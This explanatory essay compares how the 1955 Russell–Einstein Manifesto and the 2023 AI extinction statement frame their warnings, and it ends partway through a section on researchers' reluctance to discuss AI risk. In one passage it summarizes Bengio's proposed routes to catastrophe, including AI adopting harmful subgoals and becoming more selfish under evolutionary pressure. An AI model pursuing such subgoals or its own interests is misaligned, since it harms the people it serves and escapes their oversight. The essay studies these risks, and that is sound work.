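# Common humanity or global priority: how the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the 2023 AI extinction statement frame their warnings

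## The two warnings and what they say

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) is a warning about nuclear war by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein. Russell read it to the press in London on 9 July 1955, and nine other scientists added their names. The *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence about artificial intelligence (AI), published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It initially had more than 350 signatories. Both groups of signatories warned of human extinction. The 1955 signatories wanted readers to think of themselves as members of one species and wanted an end to war, while the 2023 signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

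### From Bikini to Caxton Hall

The atomic bombs of 1945 got their energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an explosion of that kind to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs by the end of 1953, according to the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*. The two countries led opposite sides of the Cold War, the long standoff between a Western bloc and a communist one.

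On 1 March 1954 the US government exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The explosion vaporized some ten million tons of sand, coral and water. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* reports that the fallout cloud was 100 miles wide and that more than 230 people were evacuated from three atolls.

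The cloud also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, with 23 men on board. Their skin blistered and their hair came out in clumps, according to the history-of-science magazine Distillations. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun broke the story in Japan, where it became a national obsession. The US Atomic Energy Commission at first described the test as routine. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died later that year.

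Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, studied the radioactivity that fell on the boat. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), he recalls deducing from it that the bomb had three stages: fission, fusion, then fission again. The extra fission accounted for the huge fallout, a feature the US authorities were trying to conceal. Rotblat told Russell, who gave a radio talk on the danger in December 1954 and then drafted a joint statement for eminent scientists to sign.

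Einstein signed shortly before he died on 18 April 1955. The manifesto had eleven signatories: Russell, Einstein, Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. Most were physicists, but Muller was a geneticist and Pauling a chemist. Nine of the eleven already held a Nobel Prize. According to Rotblat, Russell cared even more about political balance than about prizes, but only partly achieved it. No Soviet scientist signed. Infeld, from Poland, was the only signatory from a communist country, and Joliot-Curie, from France, was the only Western laureate among them who was a declared member of a communist party.

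Russell launched the manifesto at a press conference in Caxton Hall, London. The organizers feared a low turnout and first booked a small room, but as word spread they moved to a larger one and then to the largest hall in the building. On the Saturday of the launch, newspaper, radio and television reporters from many countries filled it. Rotblat chaired because Russell was worried about technical questions on the hydrogen bomb. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account based on Russell's papers, mentions skeptical and hostile reactions, some from scientists who had declined to sign.

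### The Manifesto in order

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto opens by calling on scientists to hold a conference to assess the perils of weapons of mass destruction and discuss a draft resolution, which appears at the end of the text. The signatories then say they speak as human beings, whose species may not continue to exist, and "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed". They acknowledge that the world is full of conflicts, and that the struggle between communism and anti-communism overshadows the others.

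The signatories then address the reader directly as "you". They write that almost everybody who follows politics has strong feelings about these conflicts, but ask readers to set those feelings aside, "if you can", and consider themselves only as members of a biological species with a remarkable history. In return, they promise to try not to use a single word that would appeal to one group more than another, because "All, equally, are in peril", and people who understand the peril may be able to avert it together.

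The 1955 signatories also say that people must learn to ask how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for every side, instead of how their own side can win, because in their view no steps toward military victory exist any longer.

The signatories then turn to the physical danger of nuclear war, which they say most people still picture as the obliteration of cities. One hydrogen bomb could obliterate London, New York or Moscow, but they count this among "the minor disasters". If everyone in those three cities died, the world might recover within a few centuries. They consider fallout the larger threat. A bomb could now be built that is 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If it exploded near the ground or under water, it would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would sink slowly and fall as deadly dust or rain over a very wide area. The signatories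 cite the Japanese fishermen and their catch of fish, which such dust has already contaminated.

The signatories then turn to extinction, writing that the best authorities agree a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". (The copy of Russell and Einstein's *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) hosted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History omits "quite".) Many bombs could bring "universal death", sudden for a minority and slow for everyone else, through disease. They report that experts do not call the worst outcome certain but cannot rule it out. As far as they have found, an expert's view depends on knowledge rather than politics, and "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

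The Russell–Einstein Manifesto builds to a central choice, "Shall we put an end to the human race: or shall mankind renounce war?" Joliot-Curie added a note that the second half should be read as renouncing war "as a means of settling differences between States". The signatories admit that abolishing war would demand distasteful limits on national sovereignty. Joliot-Curie added that everyone must agree to these limits and that they must serve everyone's interests. But the signatories suggest that the biggest obstacle may be that the word "mankind" feels vague. People hardly imagine that the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren, so they hope that war can go on as long as governments prohibit modern weapons.

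Russell and Einstein call that hope illusory. They argue that if the two blocs agreed in peacetime not to use hydrogen bombs and war then broke out, the agreement would lapse. Both sides would start manufacturing the bombs at once, because a side that made them would defeat a side that did not. An agreement to renounce nuclear weapons therefore cannot be the final answer while war remains possible. The signatories would still welcome one as a first step, because any agreement between East and West lowers tension, and because each side would have less cause to fear a surprise attack like the one on Pearl Harbor if it believed the other had really disarmed. They want the agreement to be part of a general reduction of armaments, and Muller stated for the record that this must mean a balanced reduction of all arms.

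The closing appeal returns to loyalty. The signatories say that most of them "are not neutral in feeling" about East and West, but that war must not decide the dispute if the outcome is to satisfy anybody, whether communist or anti-communist, Asian, European or American, White or Black. The best-known line follows: "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest." The manifesto says that doing so would open the way to "a new Paradise", while failing to do so would leave the risk of universal death.

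The manifesto ends with a resolution, written in drier language. The signatories invite "this Congress" (the scientific conference they are proposing), and through it the world's scientists and the general public, to subscribe to the resolution. Its premise is that any future world war will certainly involve nuclear weapons, which threaten humanity's continued existence. It therefore urges governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes, and to find peaceful means of settling all their disputes. The signatories address most of the manifesto to readers anywhere in the world, but in the resolution they invite those readers to join them in calling on governments to act.

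### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that concern about such systems grew over the following months. Some of the concern was about misinformation, bias and plagiarism, and some was about systems that might develop human-like abilities and use them to cause harm.

The first widely signed warning that spring was the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. It also called for other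 measures, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter drew more than 1,000 signatures at first and has since passed 31,000. Executives of the major AI companies did not support it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) noted when the next warning appeared two months later.

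The executives who had not signed the previous warning did sign the next one, the 2023 statement. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the more than 350 first signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, headed the list. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the award with them, did not sign. *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (The Spokesman-Review, 2023) counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind.

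The Center for AI Safety's website divided signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group included a US congressman, a former UN disarmament official and the climate writer Bill McKibben. A few of the scientists worked at Chinese universities. Organizers checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the release coincided with a US–EU Trade and Technology Council meeting in Sweden, where politicians and technology leaders were due to discuss regulation.

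The one-sentence statement appears below a four-sentence preamble more than twice its length. The preamble begins by saying that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public are talking more and more about many kinds of AI risk, yet people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The center says the statement is meant to "open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take these severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who privately worries about extinction learns from a public list that colleagues worry too, and that those colleagues can also see one another's names.

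### The 22 words, phrase by phrase

The first twelve words of the 2023 statement are its demand, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the other ten are a comparison, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagree about specific risks and remedies.

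"Mitigating" means making something less likely or less severe. A signatory commits to reducing the risk, but not necessarily to eliminating it, and the word covers anything from safety research to a ban. It is also the grammatical subject of the sentence, where one would expect a person or an institution. This makes the wording agentless, so the reader learns what should happen but not who should do it.

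"Risk of extinction" refers to a possibility, with no probability or date attached. The signatories do not specify whose extinction they mean, but it is clearly humanity's. "From AI" identifies the source of the danger but not how it would lead to extinction. It also covers every AI system, present or future. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety used the narrower phrase "advanced, future AI systems".

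The 2023 statement includes no mechanism by which AI could cause extinction, and people could sign it without accepting any of those proposed elsewhere. The center's newsletter had just summarized four that Bengio thought possible, and DW reported them. A malicious person might instruct an AI to do harm; developers might specify a goal badly; an AI might adopt subgoals that reach its target but do too much harm; and something like evolutionary pressure might make AI systems more selfish over time. Hendrycks also mentioned "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI" in an email to a broadcaster, which Bova (2023) quoted in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*.

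A "global priority" is something that deserves attention and resources worldwide ahead of other things. The signatories wrote "a" priority, so they do not put AI first. By writing "should be", they judge how the world ought to rank its problems without saying how far it already ranks them that way.

Read strictly, "alongside other" groups the risk from AI with other risks without claiming that it is as likely or as bad as they are. Much of the publicity went further. The headline of the center's press release put extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose wrote of a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

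The statement calls that group "societal-scale risks", a wider category than extinction, since a pandemic or a nuclear war can devastate whole societies and still leave survivors. "Such as" marks pandemics and nuclear war as examples, so the group could include other dangers. The Center for AI Safety uses the phrase regularly. On a 2024 copy of the statement's page, it describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence".

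### What a frame is

A frame is the choice of what a message emphasizes: the problem, the people it concerns, and the kind of response it calls for. A reporter could have told the story of the Lucky Dragon's fishermen as an accident at a test site, which would concern people who sail near Bikini and make a larger exclusion zone the obvious response. Russell and Einstein presented the same burns and dust as a sign of what fallout could do to everyone, which called for an end to war. Because the same facts can be framed differently, a reader can accept a warning's facts and still reject its frame.

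The Manifesto is a shared-humanity appeal, a warning that asks people to set aside nation, party and creed and to judge as members of one species. The signatories explicitly tell readers which question to stop asking and which to ask instead. The 2023 statement uses priority framing, which presents a danger as one of several that deserve attention and resources, and indicates where it ranks. It does this through its grammar, mostly with the words "priority" and "alongside".

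Both warnings could have been framed differently. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute warned about AI by emphasizing an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and objecting to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions about the technology. That framing leads to a call for a halt that named parties must carry out.

| | The Manifesto (1955) | The 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
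| Speaker | Eleven signatories, ten of them scientists, who write as "human beings" | AI researchers, company heads and other public figures; the sentence has no "we" |
| Addressee | "You", any reader in East or West; in the resolution, governments | Nobody in particular |
| Danger | War with hydrogen bombs, chiefly through fallout | Extinction "from AI", by no stated route |
| Who is at risk | Everyone equally, including the reader's children and grandchildren | Humanity, by implication |
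| What the signatories request | Set loyalties aside, renounce war and settle disputes peacefully; nuclear disarmament as a first step | Make reducing the risk a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war |
| Who is to act | Scientists (confer), scientists and the public (subscribe to the resolution), governments (acknowledge that world war is futile, find peaceful means) | Unstated; "global" gives only the scale |

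## The case for appealing to common humanity

Russell's appeal to common humanity is the last step of an argument about self-interest. A reader who cares nothing for strangers but wants to stay alive could still accept it. Russell (1954) first gave the argument in *Man's Peril*, a BBC radio talk of 23 December 1954, and reused most of the wording in the Manifesto.

### Russell's argument

In Russell's own terms, the argument goes like this:

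1. No side can win a war with hydrogen bombs.
2. Such a war would be disastrous to all parties, so on this one point their interests coincide.
3. People miss this because they have strong feelings about the conflict and judge it as partisans.
4. If they judge as members of one species, and understand the peril, there is hope that they can avert it together.

The claim that nobody can win is about what a war can achieve. Bone (2001), in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, quotes Russell as impatient with people who found the bomb more wicked than older weapons. Russell thought war had always been as wicked as people knew how to make it, but now it "has ceased to be able to achieve its ends". This holds only if each side can ruin the other even after a surprise attack.

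A war with hydrogen bombs would not have to cause extinction for both sides to lose. Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, quotes a letter to Russell from Lord Adrian, a British physiologist, who expected such a war, if it were a major one, to bring a complete breakdown of civilization and a return to the dark ages. Some people in power disagreed. When the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in March 1954 that another world war would destroy world civilization, rivals in the Soviet leadership countered that only capitalist civilization would collapse. According to Bone, the episode seriously weakened Malenkov, who lost his post the following February.

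Extinction matters to the argument because it gives bystanders a stake in preventing war. If a war ruined only the United States and the Soviet Union, only they would share an interest in avoiding it, and a Brazilian might reasonably leave the matter to them. But fallout would threaten Brazil too, and Russell told his listeners that a world war was likely to "exterminate friend and foe equally and neutrals likewise". Without a claim like this, the signatories could not have written that everyone was equally in peril, and they would have had reason to address two governments instead of the whole species.

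The common interest is also very narrow, because both sides can rank nuclear war as the worst outcome and disagree about everything else. The argument fails for anybody who would rather die than live under the other system, though Russell said on the radio that he did not want peace through "an abject submission of the West".

A shared dread of war also doesn't show that either side should give up its bombs. A government might conclude that the dread keeps the peace, which is the theory of deterrence. Russell came close to conceding this in an unpublished typescript of late 1955, quoted by Bone, in which he wrote that the world owed the preservation of peace to the existence of nuclear weapons on both sides. This seems like the biggest gap in the argument, since a believer in deterrence can accept that nobody would win a war and still want to keep the weapons. Russell's best reply is that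 deterrence leaves war possible. The National WWII Museum reads the Manifesto as worst-case reasoning, in which the possibility of annihilation is enough to rule war out. The reply persuades only if abolishing war is feasible and attempting it is no more dangerous than deterrence.

Russell blamed partisanship, ignorance and the vagueness of the word "mankind" for people's failure to see their common interest. As evidence that partisanship was to blame, he said that experts' views on the danger seemed to depend on how much they knew and not on their politics. If so, the facts look the same from Moscow and from Washington, and loyalty keeps people from seeing them. But this evidence came from Russell's own inquiries, and he did not report how many experts he had asked or how he had picked them. The physicist Niels Bohr told Russell in a March 1955 letter, quoted by Nickerson, that the perils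 were "now common knowledge". If Bohr was right, ignorance explains little of the failure and partisanship must explain a great deal of it.

Averting the danger together requires people on both sides to change how they judge. Russell said in the talk that it was "emphatically not enough" for one side alone to understand. Ordinary partisans must also be capable of the change, but Russell asked less of them than it sounds. On the radio he asked people to set their feelings aside only "for the moment", a phrase he left out of the Manifesto. In February 1955 he wrote to Joliot-Curie that people with scientific detachment should be able to reach an "intellectual neutrality" however little they felt neutral, as Nickerson reports. A reader could go on detesting communism and still do everything Russell asked, just as a juror who dislikes the defendant can still follow the evidence.

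### From the broadcast to the Manifesto

In November 1954 a BBC producer told Russell that his talk, "Man's Peril", would be followed on later dates by talks from a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister, to give the views of three generations. Russell, who was 82, answered that he had in mind "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind to turn back from universal suicide", and that the BBC could surely find some other old man. The BBC gave way and broadcast the talk straight after the nine o'clock news, to between six and seven million people.

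The editorial notes in the *Collected Papers* edition of Russell show that in the first dictated draft of his broadcast talk, he appealed "as man to men" and asked listeners to remember their "manhood". He changed these to "human being to human beings" and "humanity" before the broadcast. A few months later he made the first version of the Manifesto by marking up a typescript of the talk.

| | "Man's Peril" | The Manifesto |
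|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "not as a Briton, not as a European", but as a human being | "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed" |
| Largest possible bomb | 25,000 times Hiroshima | 2,500 times Hiroshima |
| Would a war end the human race? | It is "quite likely" to | It "might quite possibly" do so |
| If people cannot forget their quarrels | "nothing lies before you but universal death" | "the risk of universal death" |
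| Authorities | Quotations from two air marshals and Lord Adrian | No quotations; eleven signatures |
| Animals | They will perish too, with all life on the planet | No mention |
| Human achievement | A passage on science, art, literature and religion | "a remarkable history" |
| Loved ones | In the script, but not in the talk as broadcast | People and "those whom they love" may soon die in agony |

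The lower figure for the bomb probably comes from the American physicist Ralph Lapp, who pointed out in May 1954 that bombs above fifty megatons, or about 2,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would bring diminishing returns. On the same scale, Russell's original figure corresponds to a 500-megaton bomb, more than thirty times the yield of the Bravo test.

The Manifesto removed a contradiction in Russell's talk by changing "quite likely" to "might quite possibly". In the talk, Russell said the best authorities were unanimous in thinking that a war was quite likely to end the human race. A minute or two later, he said that none of them called the worst results certain, only possible. The new wording is also much easier to believe, because it requires the authorities to agree only that extinction is possible, not that it is likely.

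The ending changed in the same direction. On the radio, Russell prophesied that people would die unless they forgot their quarrels. The Manifesto warned of this as a risk and left readers to judge whether it was tolerable. That warning was less frightening, but a physicist could sign it. It also made the argument depend on how much was at stake, because the Manifesto did not claim that the odds were high.

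The Manifesto also used authorities better than Russell's radio broadcast had. In the broadcast, Russell quoted two air marshals, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, who had said that a world war could mean general suicide or total destruction. He left out that both also thought hydrogen bombs might keep the peace. Slessor had told television viewers that year that the weapons were a reason for "real hope and encouragement". Adrian, the third authority, later refused to sign the Manifesto. Signatures avoid the problem of selective quotation, because a signatory has seen the whole text and agreed to it.

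Even so, the signatures did not give every part of the Manifesto equal authority. In July 1955 Russell told Muller that a conference of scientists should not discuss how to avoid war, because that was a political matter in which scientists "have no special competence". Nickerson finds some tension between such remarks and Russell's calls for scientists to take a public role. The Manifesto contains the same tension. Its signatories, some of whom had relevant expertise, could speak with authority about fallout. When they said that humanity must renounce war, they had no more authority than any other reader, which fits their claim to be speaking as human beings.

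In making these cuts, Russell lost one of his best lines about partisanship, that animals would die as well, "whom no one can accuse of Communism or anti-Communism". But the same sentence claimed that war would exterminate all life on Earth, which went well beyond anything he quoted. He also lost his explanation of why the species was worth saving, though an argument from self-interest does not need one. The talk briefly praised what people had discovered and made in the past 6,000 years, while the Manifesto says only that nobody could want humanity to disappear.

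Russell wrote the sentence about loved ones a week before the broadcast, as part of material added to bring the talk up to length, but left it out on air. It remained in the typescript that he later marked up for the Manifesto. So the Manifesto has less about the cosmos than the talk did, and more about the reader's own family.

Russell also removed phrases that sounded Western. He replaced "Iron Curtain" with "East and West" and cut the remark about the submission of the West. He dropped a list of other conflicts between Jews and Arabs, Indians and Pakistanis, and white and Black people in Africa.

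### Looking for signatures on both sides

In his letters to Einstein, Russell first proposed a statement by "say, six men of the very highest scientific repute", with Einstein at their head. Einstein agreed and left the drafting to Russell. According to Bone, Einstein thought that politically tinged people such as Joliot-Curie could take part if people from the other side offset them.

On 5 April 1955 Russell sent Einstein a text and a list of fifteen other people to invite. In a brief reply dated 11 April, Einstein thanked him, said he was "gladly willing to sign your excellent statement", and agreed with the choice of names. According to McMaster University, Russell learned of Einstein's death from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and assumed that the plan was finished, then found the letter at his hotel.

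Five of the fifteen signed: Born, Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Powell and Yukawa. The ten who did not were Adrian, Bohr, Homi Bhabha, Alexander Haddow, Otto Hahn, Li Sze Kuang, Wolfgang Pauli, Manne Siegbahn, Dmitri Skobeltzyn and Harold Urey. Russell had particularly wanted a Russian (Skobeltzyn), a Chinese (Li) and an Indian (Bhabha) to sign, but none of them did.

That made Joliot-Curie, the French communist, very important. He presided over the World Peace Council and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, both of which leaned toward Moscow. A friend of his recalled Russell telling him in April 1955, "I am an anti-Communist", and adding that he was anxious to work with him precisely because he was a communist. The reasoning is sound, because when political opponents agree about a danger, a skeptic can't attribute their agreement to shared politics.

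Russell made concessions to get Joliot-Curie's signature. Bone traces several changes in the draft to Joliot-Curie, who worked through the London physicist Eric Burhop. Russell removed a proposal for neutral states to investigate the effects of nuclear war, and put a call for a scientific conference at the top. Russell himself added the paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, although he disapproved of that policy. He told Muller he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". This explains why the signatories awkwardly both dismiss a ban on the bomb and welcome one.

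After Einstein died, Russell could not change the text without losing Einstein's signature, but Joliot-Curie kept trying to change it. Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 58834* (1995), a catalogue entry, lists a "Declaration" that Joliot-Curie sent on 7 June, with Russell's marks in the margin showing where the two versions differed. Not long before the launch, Joliot-Curie wrote that he feared he could not sign. According to an extract from Russell's autobiography on the Japanese page *最悪の事態の回避* ("Avoiding the Worst"), a colleague, Pierre Biquard, came from Paris the night before the press conference to discuss the objections. They settled on footnotes, and Biquard signed on Joliot-Curie's behalf.

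The footnotes reflect Cold War disagreements. In disarmament talks, the Soviet Union wanted all the major powers to cut their conventional forces by about a third. The Western powers had fewer soldiers, so they wanted "balanced" cuts, the same word Muller used in his footnote. Joliot-Curie's note says war should end as a means of settling differences between states. This leaves out civil wars and revolutions, which a communist might not want to renounce. His demand that any limits on sovereignty have everyone's agreement would also have suited the Soviet government, which had rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

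The manifesto's footnotes record the signatories' disagreements about remedies. Someone could fairly object that needing them made the signatories' promise to forget their quarrels hollow, but none of the eleven asked for a reservation about the claim that everyone was in peril, or about the resolution. This is about as much agreement as Russell's argument needs, since he never said that the two sides' interests coincided on anything except avoiding the war.

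### The people who refused

Scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign, according to History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*. Their refusal is a more serious problem than the footnotes, because Russell's hope depended on both sides understanding the danger.

The gap narrowed over the next two years. In July 1957, 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash for the first of the conferences that the Manifesto had called for. Three came from the Soviet Union and one from China. One of the Soviet scientists was Skobeltzyn, who had not signed in 1955. It is hard to infer his own opinions from either his absence or his presence. Bone reports that when the organizers invited the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza to an earlier version of the meeting, a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee judged the trip "inappropriate". Russell hoped for scientists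 who would represent only themselves, but Muller told him that people from communist countries would have to count as delegates.

The Western scientists who refused had more varied reasons, and Nickerson quotes their letters. Bohr asked what new information a declaration could contain. Adrian thought nobody needed scientists to tell them that a major war would be a catastrophe, and Urey told the *New York Times* that everyone already knew it. They had a point that the facts were familiar, but it was news that a leading French communist and a well-known anti-communist agreed about them in the Manifesto. Russell said later that he and Einstein had hoped to show that political differences need not prevent agreement among scientists.

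Adrian and Bhabha also worried about their own impartiality. Adrian was informally involved with bodies investigating the risks of hydrogen bomb tests and wanted to remain an impartial adviser. Bhabha's group in India was collecting data on the effects of the weapons, and he did not want to commit himself before it had finished. This is a good reason for an individual to abstain, but it is a problem for the whole approach, because the people with the most relevant knowledge may also have the strongest reasons not to sign.

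Pauli doubted that a resolution by scientists could move governments, because the necessary "ethical force" would require a broader base. Russell could answer that the signatories had invited the general public to subscribe to the resolution. Siegbahn's objection is harder to answer. He observed that Eisenhower, Stalin and Stalin's successors had all declared that they hated war, so asking governments to find peaceful solutions would achieve little. The signatories asked for something more specific than a love of peace in the resolution, but a government could publicly admit that world war was futile and continue to arm.

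Other objections concerned who else would sign. Urey wrote that he did not mind communists from communist countries but disliked communists from democratic ones, and brought up Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in the War of Independence. Hahn refused because Russell's list had too many communists and people living in the East. Haddow, a British cancer researcher, said he would feel out of place unless the British signatories were more representative of British science. After the launch, he wrote again to congratulate Russell and wondered whether he had failed in his duty.

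Hahn and Born's alternative was to leave the communists out. On 15 July 1955, six days after Russell's press conference, eighteen Nobel laureates with Western sympathies issued a similar warning, the Mainau Declaration. Infeld had recommended this approach to Born, even though he came from communist Poland, because he thought an initiative by Western scholars would be most valuable without any known communists. There is a real case for this, since a suspicious American might listen to a warning from trusted Westerners but dismiss the same warning with Joliot-Curie's name on it.

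Born signed both the Mainau Declaration and the Manifesto, though Russell mistakenly left his name off the Manifesto's first release. Eventually, 52 laureates signed the Mainau Declaration. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, judges that it had less impact than the Manifesto because it lacked Einstein's name and was limited to non-communists. These two explanations are difficult to separate, but Einstein's name probably mattered a lot. According to History News Network, the press was skeptical of the Manifesto at first and then treated it favorably, partly because of the drama of his deathbed endorsement.

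### Does "humanity" take sides?

Some press coverage was mocking. Time referred to Russell's "end-of-the-world radio speeches" and called Joliot-Curie's first message to him a "glowing fan letter". Critics also made the more serious charge that an appeal in the name of humanity helped Moscow. The Soviet Union and its allies had been running a peace campaign for years, including the Stockholm Peace Appeal of 1950, a petition to ban nuclear weapons. Siegbahn told Russell that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions as propaganda. The American philosopher Sidney Hook later told him that communists were using him as a weapon in their political war against the United States. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that critical histories have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.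 They add that Soviet attempts to influence such debates are well documented, but their effect on policy remains unclear.

Russell agreed that a ban on nuclear weapons alone would favor the Soviet Union, which had more soldiers and was closer to Western Europe. This was one reason he wanted to abolish war and not just the bomb, and it makes the Manifesto's main demand more even-handed than the Stockholm petition. In October 1955 he wrote to a worried colleague that he did not see that communists would use him any more than he would use them. He thought communists were exactly the people who needed to hear that a great war could not serve their interests.

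The appeal did eventually reach some Soviet leaders. History News Network traces the "new thinking" of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, to the Manifesto, and quotes his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as saying that it had offered politicians the key to the age's most troublesome riddles. This was three decades after the Manifesto appeared, and leaders' accounts of what inspired them are weak evidence about causes. But the example does count against the idea that the appeal could only weaken the West.

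The German jurist Carl Schmitt raised a more general philosophical objection to speaking in humanity's name in *The Concept of the Political* (1932). Humanity as such cannot wage war, Schmitt argued, because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet. A state that claims to fight for humanity is therefore taking a universal word for its own use and implying that its enemy falls outside humanity, which can make the war more brutal. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Manifesto, which named no enemy and asked every government to give up war. But it applies very well to what Russell himself had been saying eight years before the Manifesto.

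In 1947 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had refused its proposal for international control of atomic energy, the Baruch plan. That year Russell published a pamphlet that began from a premise he would later share with the Manifesto's other signatories, that mankind could not long survive unless it prevented great wars. But he drew a different conclusion from it than the Manifesto did. He argued that the way to prevent such wars was a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons, and that the first step was to make the Soviet Union accept international control. If diplomatic pressure failed, he thought, war was inevitable sooner or later, and it would be less destructive if it came soon and if many nations supported the United States. Elsewhere he defined aggression as any act of war without the approval of the international authority. Blitz points out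 that, by this definition, a war by an American-led alliance to impose control would not have counted as aggression.

Einstein read an article of Russell's along these lines and wrote to him in November 1947, offering to reprint it for a committee of atomic scientists if Russell would change it. Einstein wanted world government too, but he thought the Baruch plan was hard for the Soviets to accept because it made demands of them immediately, while the United States would decide when to hand over its own bombs. He warned that Russell's account of Soviet intentions would increase the danger of a preventive war, and he did not want to encourage a feeling of superiority already spreading in America. Russell refused. He had favored appeasement before 1939 and regretted it, and he now thought the only hope of peace, a slender one, lay in "frightening Russia".

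The Manifesto's impartiality did not come naturally to Russell, its main author. Blitz attributes his change of mind to events: the Soviet Union backed down over Berlin in 1949, the Korean War did not spread to Europe, and by the mid-1950s both sides had enough bombs to devastate each other and the world. Russell himself recalled gradually coming to blame the danger more on the United States and less on Russia, so a critic could say that he had simply changed sides. But he was still writing and speaking against communism in 1955, and he had the draft checked for anything that might offend communists while also accommodating Muller's Western reservation.

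The episode also shows how much the argument depends on its claim that nobody can win. Russell cared about the survival of the species in 1947 too, but while only one side had the bomb, that concern led him to favor threatening the other. He made an impartial appeal only once both sides could destroy each other. Einstein, by contrast, was already asking how the American plan looked from Moscow when the United States was the only country with the bomb.

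## The case for ranking AI extinction as a global priority

Russell thought that partisanship kept people from judging the danger of nuclear war properly. The organizers of the 2023 statement saw a different problem in their own audience, believing that many AI researchers already worried about extinction but kept quiet in public out of embarrassment or fear for their careers. This explains a lot about the statement, including why it is so short.

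### A taboo among researchers

According to *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk* (Fung, 2023), David Krueger, then a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement. In 2012 Krueger had followed Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He concluded that it might produce superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people in all areas, within a few decades. He went to study under Bengio in Montreal, hoping that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about the question, as he later told Canadian members of parliament. For most of his time in the field, extinction was a "taboo topic", and researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it".

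In *Facing AI extinction*, published about six weeks before the statement, Krueger (2023) blamed the field's history for researchers' neglect of the risk. AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrow tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. He added that the worry is easy to dismiss because no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone.

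Krueger told O'Brien, who covered the statement for the Associated Press, that people used to mock him for his concerns. He thought scientists also held back because they didn't want to seem to suggest that AI is conscious or "doing something magic". In his view, an AI system could threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting its own goals.

Hendrycks similarly described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The organizers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The text then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed.

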